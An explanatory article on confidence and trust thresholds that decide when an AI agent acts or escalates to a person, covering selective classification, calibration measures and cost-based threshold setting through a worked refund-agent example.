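# Changing confidence and trust thresholds in AI systems: when to act, when to hold back, and what it does to reliability

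## What a decision gate does and the two ways it can be wrong

A decision gate is a rule that lets an automated system act on a decision only when a score for that decision is high enough. Otherwise, the system does something else, such as asking a person. Developers put gates in software that screens medical scans, and in agents that can spend money or run commands on a company's machines. The threshold is the lowest score at which the system acts. Some developers keep it fixed, while others use a dynamic threshold, which changes with factors such as the stakes of the case, the time reviewers have, or how many errors the system has made lately.

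A gate makes a false acceptance when it lets through a decision that is wrong or should not have been allowed, and a false rejection when it holds back a decision that was right. Moving the threshold makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common, so choosing a threshold means considering how many errors of each kind it produces and how much harm each kind does.

### The parts of a gate

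For example, a software agent might handle refund requests for an online shop. For each request, the agent proposes either paying or refusing, but doesn't act yet. The system then computes a score for the proposal, and the gate compares that score with the threshold. The gate either accepts the proposal and carries it out, or sends it to the fallback, which is whatever happens to proposals the gate doesn't accept. If the agent proposes refusing a refund and the gate accepts that proposal, the customer's request is refused.

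The system's fallback may be to abstain, giving no answer and taking no action, or to escalate, passing the case to a person or a stronger system. It may also try again or take a safer action, such as delaying the payment for a day. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that decline to answer, mentions passing such cases to human experts or more powerful models, or collecting more data.

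Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the gate as two functions. The first, h, turns a case x into a proposed decision h(x), and the second, g, produces the score g(x, h). With a threshold τ, the output is h(x) if g(x, h) ≥ τ, and otherwise ⊥, which means "no decision". The score can be any number that tends to be higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, and need not be a probability.

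The number in the refund system is a confidence score, which estimates how likely a single decision is to be right. A trust score rates an agent on its record over many decisions. An agent that has handled refunds correctly for years may have low confidence in a case where it cannot read the receipt, but its trust score is still high. A new agent, or one that an attacker has tampered with, can report a confidence of 0.99 on every case without any record to support it. A system can use both scores, for instance by lowering the confidence threshold for agents with a good record.

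### Origin in character recognition

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the mathematics of such a gate in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise could leave a signal ambiguous between two characters. Chow's design computed the probability of each character given the signal, and rejected the signal when the highest probability fell below a fixed level. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. He also allowed some errors to count more than others, since reading a 4 as a 9 may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk.

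*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) examined the drawbacks of letting a character-reading machine reject characters. Rejected characters were scanned again or inspected by hand. The exchange of errors for rejections was "seldom one for one", because the machine also rejected some characters it would have read correctly.

Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Later authors kept Chow's rule as the reference point. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states it in its usual modern form, where the cost of a rejection relative to an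 error determines the threshold.

The current terms are more recent. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. They judged such classifiers by coverage, the share of all cases on which the system acts, and selective risk, the share of those cases it gets wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes these as "two antagonistic quantities". One common view is that the best gate has the most coverage possible while keeping selective risk within a set limit.

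### A worked example: 1,000 refund decisions

Suppose that the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions, and that its confidence scores fall into four groups.

| Confidence score | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 925 | 75 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct decisions. For example, exactly 95% of the 300 decisions scored at 0.95 are right. Real scores rarely match this well without correction. A trust score that recorded only the agent's success rate would be 0.925 for all 1,000 decisions, so it could not separate the safest 500 from the 50 that are right only half the time.

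With a threshold of 0.90, the agent acts on the two upper groups. These contain 800 decisions, 20 of them wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 20/800, or 2.5%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong decisions that the gate lets through, here 20 of 75. The false rejection rate is the share of right decisions that it holds back, here 145 of 925 (120 from the group at 0.80 and 25 from the group at 0.50).

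| Threshold | Decisions acted on | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 75 | 100% | 7.5% | 75 of 75 (100%) | 0 of 925 (0%) |
| 0.75 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5.3% | 50 of 75 (67%) | 25 of 925 (2.7%) |
| 0.90 | 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% | 20 of 75 (27%) | 145 of 925 (16%) |
| 0.97 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | 5 of 75 (6.7%) | 430 of 925 (46%) |

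Going down the table, false acceptances fall and false rejections rise, and preventing each error requires holding back more decisions. Introducing a threshold of 0.75 holds back 50 decisions and prevents 25 errors, one for every two decisions. Raising it to 0.90 holds back another 150 and prevents 30 more errors, one for every five. Raising it to 0.97 holds back another 300 and prevents only 15 more, one for every twenty. Chow proved in the 1970 paper that the optimal rule always behaves like this. As the threshold rises, the share of errors among the next cases rejected is one minus the threshold, so the early rejections prevent the most errors per case.

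The same result makes it possible to estimate errors from the scores alone, without checking any refunds. At a threshold of 0.90, the estimate is 500 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.05 = 20 wrong decisions. Chow pointed out that this is useful because finding errors usually takes human inspection, while a machine can easily count its own rejections. The calculation fails if the scores are badly calibrated.

A threshold above 0.99 would prevent all 75 errors, but only by blocking all 1,000 decisions. Rejecting everything is sometimes the only way to guarantee zero errors, even when an error-free classifier exists. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed this for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. For some distributions of cases, a learner that has a finite number of examples and must guarantee zero errors has to reject every case.

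### Why a better score helps and a rescaled one does not

For a given set of proposed decisions, only better discrimination lowers both error rates at once. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right decisions above wrong ones, regardless of the score's scale. If a second score for the same 1,000 refunds had 10 wrong decisions in its top 800 instead of 20, coverage would still be 80%, but the false acceptance rate would drop from 27% to 13% and the false rejection rate from 16% to 15%. A perfect ranking would put all 925 right decisions above all 75 wrong ones, and a threshold between the two groups would make no errors.

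Changing the scale of a score has no such effect. If the shop squared every confidence score, 0.95 would become about 0.90, 0.80 would become 0.64, and the scores would no longer be calibrated. Yet a threshold of 0.81, the square of 0.90, would accept the same 800 decisions, with the same 20 errors. Likewise, a correction that repairs calibration but keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the available trade-offs, though it makes a sensible threshold easier to pick.

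Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap between a real gate and one with perfect ranking. If a share a of all decisions is right, a gate with perfect ranking has an accuracy of 1 at any coverage c up to a, and of a/c above that. For the refund agent at 95% coverage, the ceiling is 0.925/0.95, or 97.4%, while the actual accuracy is 94.7%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. They trace such gaps to several sources, including cases that are inherently unpredictable, a model too weak for the task and a score that ranks cases in the wrong order. In their experiments, standard calibration by rescaling improved the match between confidence and accuracy but hardly changed the ranking. Only calibrators that also used features of the individual case ranked decisions meaningfully better.

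*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) is a neural network with a separate output for deciding when to abstain. It was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With no abstention, the error was 6.79%. When an ordinary network answered only the 80% of cases in which its top class probability was highest, the error fell to 1.05%. SelectiveNet reduced it to 0.86% at the same coverage. Most of the improvement therefore came from using any gate at all. SelectiveNet's further gain may not come entirely from its abstention score, because its classifier is also trained for the chosen coverage.

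### Error rates and their denominators

At a threshold of 0.90, 20 wrong refunds get through the gate. They make up 2.0% of all decisions, which is Chow's "error rate"; 2.5% of the decisions the agent acted on, which is the selective risk; and 27% of all wrong decisions, which is the false acceptance rate. A shop could truthfully report that 97.5% of its automated refund decisions are right, even though the gate misses more than a quarter of the agent's mistakes.

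The link between the two measures is the share of proposals that were wrong to begin with. Call that share w, the false acceptance rate A and the false rejection rate R. Then

selective risk = wA / (wA + (1 − w)(1 − R)).

For the refund agent, w is 0.075, and the formula gives a selective risk of 0.020/0.800, or 2.5%. When w is small, almost any gate looks good on selective risk. If a more careful agent makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a useless gate accepts 800 of those decisions at random, about 8 errors get through. The false acceptance rate is 80%, yet selective risk is 1.0%, well below the refund agent's 2.5%, only because the agent makes so few errors.

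A large w has the opposite effect. Suppose fraudsters trick the refund agent into making 900 wrong proposals out of 1,000, and a strict gate lets through 5% of the wrong proposals and holds back 10% of the right ones. The gate accepts 45 wrong decisions and 90 right ones, so one in three of the shop's automated decisions is wrong, although the false acceptance rate is only 5%.

Someone who has to rely on an action the system has already taken needs to know the selective risk. The false acceptance rate is a better measure of the gate itself because it shows how much of the potential harm the gate stops, but it is harder to obtain. Measuring selective risk requires checking only the decisions that went through, whereas both error rates also require finding out which of the decisions sent to the fallback were right, which nobody may ever learn if the system merely abstains.

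Selective risk also leaves out false rejections, which can hide unfair treatment. Rabanser showed that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for a chosen group of people and deny them service under the pretext of uncertainty, while overall performance stays high. An auditor relying on error rates would have to compare false rejection rates between groups to notice this.

### Names in other fields

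Biometrics, the recognition of people by fingerprints, faces and the like, uses nearly the same terms. The false accept rate is the share of impostors' attempts that succeed, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that fail. Engineers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which is the value of both rates when they are equal. None of the thresholds in the refund table makes them equal, but the shop could do so by accepting the whole group at 0.99 and a random 78% of the group at 0.95. Both rates would then be about 22%. The equal error rate is a convenient single number for comparing scores, but there is usually little reason to choose a setting because it makes the two rates equal. Here, the shop would carry out about 17 wrong decisions and hold back 207 right ones, and nothing about its costs makes that the right mixture.

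Character recognition researchers call a false acceptance a "substitution error" or an "undetected error". Some gates use an uncertainty score instead of a confidence score, as in the formal definition in Rabanser's thesis, and accept a decision when the score is at or below the threshold.

The error names most likely to mislead are those used for permission checkers, programs that inspect an agent's proposed action, such as deleting a file, and block it if it looks dangerous. Here a "positive" is a dangerous action, much as a positive medical test indicates a disease. A false negative is a dangerous action that the checker failed to flag, so the action goes ahead and the error is a false acceptance. A false positive is a harmless action that the checker blocked, which is a false rejection. The names are reversed for a classifier whose positive finding is "this decision is right", so a false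 acceptance there is a false positive.

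## Choosing a confidence score and calibrating it

The refund example used perfectly calibrated scores. A developer who puts a gate around a real language model can get scores from several signals, which differ in cost and in the access they require. Most need correcting before a threshold of 0.90 comes close to meaning "right nine times in ten".

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the refund agent answers with a single word, "pay" or "refuse", the developer can use the probability the model has already computed for that word as the score. Longer answers are harder to score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of 100 tokens at 0.99 each has a probability of only 0.37. Developers often use the geometric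 mean instead, here 0.99, but this can hide an unlikely token. If one of the 100 tokens had a probability of 0.10, the mean would still be 0.97. When an agent reasons in writing before it decides, the final word may have a high probability because it follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works with any service and uses only a few extra tokens. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer, and explained in the prompt that 25 means a random guess among four options. The number depends on how the developer phrases the request, and scores may cluster near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer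 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, so a threshold below 90 would not have held back any of them.

A third signal, P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, computes it by showing the model its answer in a new chat and asking whether it is correct, with one letter for yes and another for no. The score is the probability of the "yes" letter, averaged over both orders of the options so that a preference for one position cancels out. This takes two short extra calls and access to token probabilities. The new chat may matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class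 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user.

A developer can measure confidence by how often repeated samples agree, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. The developer runs the agent 20 times on the same request, with some randomness in its output, and counts how often the most common decision appears. If 18 runs end in "pay", the score is 0.90. This takes roughly 20 times as much compute as a single run, and the developer has to group free-text answers by meaning before counting them. The score is also misleadingly high when the model repeats the same mistake. For example, an agent that misreads the shop's returns policy may make the same wrong decision in all 20 runs and score 1.00.

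A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, to predict whether the answer will be right. A developer trains it on activations recorded just before the answer in many cases with known outcomes. Each prediction then takes very little compute, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and must train a new probe for each new version of the model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that activations at the last token before the answer hold more information about confidence than token probabilities or stated confidence reveal.

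Finally, a separate model can check the proposal. This requires at least one more call, but the checker can look up the customer's order or test the agent's reasoning against the policy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a badly calibrated judge distorts whatever depends on its scores. A checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In Sánchez's test, which mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional regrading, so a checker from another company is only partly independent of the agent.

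One confidence signal can be better calibrated than another and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a developer has to measure the two properties separately. This is also why a finding that favors token probabilities and a finding that favors stated confidence can both be true. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, in models including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained on human feedback stated confidence that was more reliable than their output probabilities.

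### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A reliability diagram shows calibration. To draw one, a developer sorts decisions with known outcomes into bins by score, then plots the share of right decisions in each bin against the bin's average score. A perfectly calibrated score gives points on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the size of each bin:

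ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N is the total.

The refund agent's ECE is zero. Suppose it becomes overconfident on only one group, reporting 0.92 instead of 0.80 for the 150 decisions that are right 80% of the time. The ECE rises only to 0.15 × 0.12, or 0.018, but the effect on the gate is much larger. A threshold of 0.90 used to accept 800 decisions, 20 of them wrong. It now accepts 950, 50 of them wrong, as a threshold of 0.75 did before. Someone estimating errors from the scores would expect 32 and would discover the other 18 only by checking actual refunds.

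The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the group that is right 95% of the time reported 0.91 at the same time, the ECE would be 0.030 with separate bins for the two groups, but 0.006 with a shared bin, because one group's underconfidence would partly cancel the other's overconfidence.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right decisions accepted against the share of wrong decisions accepted as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a score that ranks no better than chance gives 0.5. The refund agent's original scores have an AUROC of 0.85.

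The same 1,000 decisions show how a score can have one property without the other. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome. A right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Scores given to the 1,000 decisions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accepted at 0.90 | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 0.85 | 0.056 | 800 | 20 |
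| 0.80 group reports 0.92 | 0.018 | 0.85 | 0.058 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.925 for every decision | 0 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Half the original score | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

Giving every decision the agent's overall success rate as its confidence score produces perfect calibration but no discrimination between correct and incorrect decisions, a problem that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes. Halving calibrated scores preserves their ranking but ruins their calibration, so a gate set at 0.90 blocks everything. The Brier score penalises both faults, which makes it a good basis for comparing models, though it doesn't show which fault a model has.

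### Temperature scaling

Recalibration replaces each score with one that better matches how often decisions turn out to be right. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks in 2017, does this by using a single number, T, to scale the logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities.

1. Collect cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the model, and record the logits for each.
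2. Divide all the logits by a trial value of T and convert them back into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.
3. Keep the T that gives the best fit. Developers usually choose the one that makes the observed outcomes most probable.
4. Divide the logits of every new case by this T, and check the result on further labelled cases.

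Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions to fit T, choosing the value with the lowest ECE, and another 1,000 for their main experiments.

With only two options, the calculation uses only the difference between the two logits, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the original score. The new score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)). For the overconfident refund agent, the T that makes the observed outcomes most probable is about 1.14. Scores of 0.99 become 0.983, scores of 0.95 become 0.930, and scores of 0.92 become 0.895, while scores of 0.50 don't change. The 150 troublesome decisions now fall just below the threshold of 0.90, so the gate again accepts 800 decisions with 20 wrong.

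Dividing every z by the same positive number keeps the cases in the same order, so raising the threshold on the uncorrected scores to 0.93 would have had the same effect. The correction also worked partly because of where the threshold happened to be. The 150 decisions now have a score of 0.895, although only 80% of them are right, so a threshold of 0.89 would let them all through again. No single value of T can correct an error that affects only part of the scale. A T of 1.76 would lower the score of these decisions to 0.80, but it would also lower the score of the group that is right 95% of the time to 0.84.

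With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by their highest probability. Suppose a model gives the four options in one case probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. In another case, it splits the probability evenly between two options, with almost nothing on the other two. The highest probabilities are 0.55 and about 0.50. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 0.39 while the second stays at about 0.50, which reverses the ranking. Kumaran and colleagues treat the AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling, which is exactly true for two options but not for their four-option questions.

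### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can correct different parts of the scale by different amounts. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right.

1. Sort the labelled cases by score and compute the share of right decisions at each score.
2. Look for neighbouring scores where the higher one has the lower share of right decisions.
3. Merge the two groups and give both the share of right decisions in the combined group.
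4. Repeat until the shares never fall as the scores rise, then use them as the new scores. A new case whose score lies between two known ones takes a value between theirs.

In the overconfident refund example, the shares of correct decisions already rise with the score (0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99), so the method replaces 0.92 with 0.80 and the calibration is perfect again. The method merges groups when a higher-scored group was right less often than a lower-scored one. If 138 of the 150 decisions scored at 0.92 were right, but only 270 of the 300 scored at 0.95, both groups would get a score of 408/450, or 0.907. A threshold could then no longer separate them. Isotonic regression can therefore create ties, but it never reverses the order of two cases.

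Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling, so it needs more labelled cases. If 120 of 150 decisions are right, the accuracy estimate of 80% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. With only 20 decisions, it would be uncertain by about 18. Temperature scaling is safer when labels are scarce because it estimates only one number. Isotonic regression suits a system that has thousands of checked decisions, or one whose errors fall in a known part of the scale.

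Both corrections may fail on a different kind of case. Moon recalibrated P(True) on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then used it to decide which questions to answer in PopQA, which ranges from popular to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, this external filter scored lower than adding a line to the prompt that restricted the model to an answer or "I abstain".

### Calibration of current models

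Developers of frontier models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The available measurements come mostly from outside researchers and use stated confidence, because that is the signal every service provides.

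*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested two models from early 2026 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model gave one confidence score before attempting each problem and another after answering. The table shows the second score.

| Model | Measure | Trivia | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ECE | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
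| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ECE | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence is off by an average of 8 percentage points on trivia, so a developer who tested it there might reasonably use the score unchanged. On logic puzzles it is off by 47 points. Poor calibration and poor ranking also need different remedies. GPT-5.4 has its worst calibration on mathematics but also its best ranking there, so recalibrating on mathematics problems could make the score useful. On trivia its ranking is only a little better than chance. Rescaling can't fix that, so a gate would need a different signal.

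Asking a model for its confidence before it attempts a question would save money, because the system could send hard cases elsewhere without trying them. Kale found this unreliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.50 before the attempt and 0.79 after it, though on logic puzzles the earlier score was better. Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, and calibration stayed much the same. Calibration was substantially worse on 201 new questions about local events in the Marathi-speaking region of India, which suggests that unfamiliar subject matter harms calibration more than an unfamiliar language does.

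ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models released between 2025 and early 2026 on 200 private questions. GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 0.069, close to the 0.053 of a human volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but smaller model than GPT-5, had 0.344. The questions mixed mental geometry and arithmetic with facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so the figures describe an unusual mixture of cases.

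For a gate, calibration near the threshold matters more than average calibration. On tasks that required filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found similar overall calibration errors for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.12 to 0.13. In the highest confidence band, however, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A gate that accepted only answers in that band would work well with GPT-5.2, even though the model's confidence is badly off elsewhere.

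Calibration errors are much larger on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports root-mean-square calibration error, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. As of May 2026, Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed errors of 38 points for GPT-5.4 Pro, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with accuracies of 36% to 46%. When the benchmark first appeared, errors exceeded 80 points. The organisers kept only questions that several leading models of the time had answered wrongly. This favours questions on which models are confident but wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to calibration on routine work such as refunds.

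Sánchez's document test covers later models, from mid-2026, though Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since succeeded them. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5 and was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 gave most of its answers a confidence of 90 or above, and in that range its average confidence was 94.5 and its accuracy 95%. When irrelevant documents were added, its accuracy in that range fell to 89%, while its confidence hardly changed. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so some of the apparent overconfidence is probably due to grading errors.

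### The effect of post-training

Part of the overconfidence comes from post-training, the stages that turn a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues saw this in models trained with human feedback and found that adjusting a single temperature largely corrected it. Moon compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that training on human or automated preferences between answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points.

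Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward does not depend on confidence, so it does not train the model to be less confident when it is wrong. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds uncertainty to the training signal and reports high accuracy and good calibration, although mainly on mathematics.

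The damage depends on when the system computes the score. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained versions of the older Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with different methods. They computed confidence from token probabilities before each model began to reason, and measured how well it predicted which problems the model would solve. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the original model and 0.320 after reinforcement learning, so the trained model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. A system that accepted cases with high scores would do worse than one that accepted cases at random.

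After the reasoning was complete, the same reinforcement-trained model had the most useful confidence scores of all the versions. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote. Restricting the vote to the most confident 10% of solutions raised this model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the accuracy of a version trained to imitate worked solutions from 59.8% to 54.4%. A developer who switches to another version of a model therefore has to retest the confidence score, even if the new version is more accurate.

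## Setting the threshold and changing it with stakes, case mix and reviewers' time

If a score is well calibrated, the cost of a review and the cost of a wrong decision determine the best threshold. Suppose the online shop pays $5 each time a person reviews a refund decision, and loses $50 on average when a wrong decision goes through. The best threshold is then 0.90. It changes when either cost changes, or when reviewers run short of time. A change in the mix of cases may require correcting the score instead.

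### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a proposed decision is right, c the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong decision. If the agent acts, it loses w with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)w. If it escalates and the reviewer always decides correctly, the cost is c. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)w < c, which means

p > 1 − c/w.

For the shop, 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. Applied to the 1,000 refund decisions, the possible thresholds cost the following.

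| Threshold | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors that go through | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | $0 | 75 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| 0.75 | 50 | $250 | 50 | $2,500 | $2,750 |
| 0.90 | 200 | $1,000 | 20 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.97 | 500 | $2,500 | 5 | $250 | $2,750 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated and cases occur at every level of confidence. The refund scores, however, fall into only four groups, so any threshold above 0.80 and up to 0.95 gives the same $2,000. The shop therefore doesn't need to know w exactly, because any error cost between $25 and $100 leads to the same decisions. If a wrong decision costs less than a review, as with a $4 refund, the threshold is below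 zero and the agent should always act.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they decide wrongly at a rate e, escalating costs c + ew, so the agent should act when p > 1 − e − c/w. With e = 0.04, the shop's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.86, which changes no decisions because no group scores between those values. With e = 0.12, it falls to 0.78, and the agent should handle the group at 0.80 itself, since acting costs an average of $10 per case and escalating costs $11.

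The formula treats e as the same for every case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies systems that pass cases from one model to another, links deferring on the first model's confidence alone to the same assumption. This assumption can easily fail. If a receipt is unreadable, the reviewer can't read it either. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 45% of the cases where the agent's confidence is 0.50. Reviewing such a case costs $27.50 on average, while acting costs $25, so the agent's least certain decisions are not worth a review, even though those at 0.80 may be. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the general point that deferring a case helps only to the extent that the expert does better than the model on it. For an unreadable receipt, asking the customer for another copy is probably better than reviewing or acting.

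A constant bias in the score effectively moves the threshold. If the agent reports p + μ instead of p, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.90 − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. In the refund example, overconfidence of 0.12 lets the group at 0.80 through, and underconfidence of 0.06 sends the group at 0.95 to reviewers. Either error raises the total cost to $2,750.

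Small biases cost little, however. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, with density f, the proof implies that a bias of μ adds fwμ²/2 to the cost per decision. If 2% of all cases fall in each percentage point of confidence (f = 2), a bias of 0.05 costs the shop $125 per 1,000 decisions, and a bias of 0.10 costs $500.

To apply the rule, a system only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore train classifiers to learn whether the probability exceeds 1 − c, where an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. This avoids the hard problem of estimating the probability itself, but each classifier is trained for a single value of c. A calibrated probability is more useful when the threshold changes, because the developer can compare it with a different threshold for each case.

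### Stakes and reversibility

Suppose a wrong decision costs $400 in 10% of the refund cases and $50 in the rest, with the $400 cases spread evenly over the four groups. The threshold for the $400 cases is 1 − 5/400, or 0.9875.

| Rule | Cost of 900 ordinary cases | Cost of 100 costly cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for all | $1,800 | $900 | $2,700 |
| 0.97 for all | $2,475 | $450 | $2,925 |
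| 0.90 for ordinary, 0.9875 for costly | $1,800 | $450 | $2,250 |

The best single threshold costs $2,700. Using two thresholds saves $450 by sending the 30 costly cases scored at 0.95 to reviewers. Acting on one of these cases costs $20 on average, while reviewing it costs $5. Raising the threshold for all cases would also send these 30 to reviewers, but it would add 270 ordinary ones.

Often the cost varies continuously. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that approves or refuses credit card transactions of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. Refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. From these figures, the bank should approve when the probability that the transaction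 is legitimate exceeds

(x + 20) / (1.02x + 40).

The threshold is about 0.60 for a $10 purchase, 0.85 for $100 and 0.96 for $1,000. It never goes above 0.98, because the bank's income from a legitimate transaction also grows with the purchase amount.

In such cases the system has to estimate the cost as well as the probability, as Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) point out in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities Are Both Unknown*. The relevant cost is the average loss when the decision is wrong, which can be higher than the average over all cases. If fraudsters mostly claim large refunds, using the average over all refunds would set the threshold too low.

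The cost of an error, w, depends on what happens afterwards. If the shop can recover a wrong payment, w is much smaller than the payment. Suppose the shop holds every $400 refund for a day, and in that time notices and cancels 90% of the wrong ones at a cost of $10 each. The expected cost of an error becomes 0.1 × $400 + 0.9 × $10, or $49, and the threshold falls from 0.9875 to about 0.90. The delay makes these decisions about as safe to automate as ordinary ones, although the shop should also count customers' annoyance at waiting as a cost. Wrong refusals may also be easier to correct than wrong payments, because a customer whose valid claim is refused will probably complain, while someone who receives money they aren't owed probably won't. Proposals to pay may therefore need a higher threshold than proposals to refuse.

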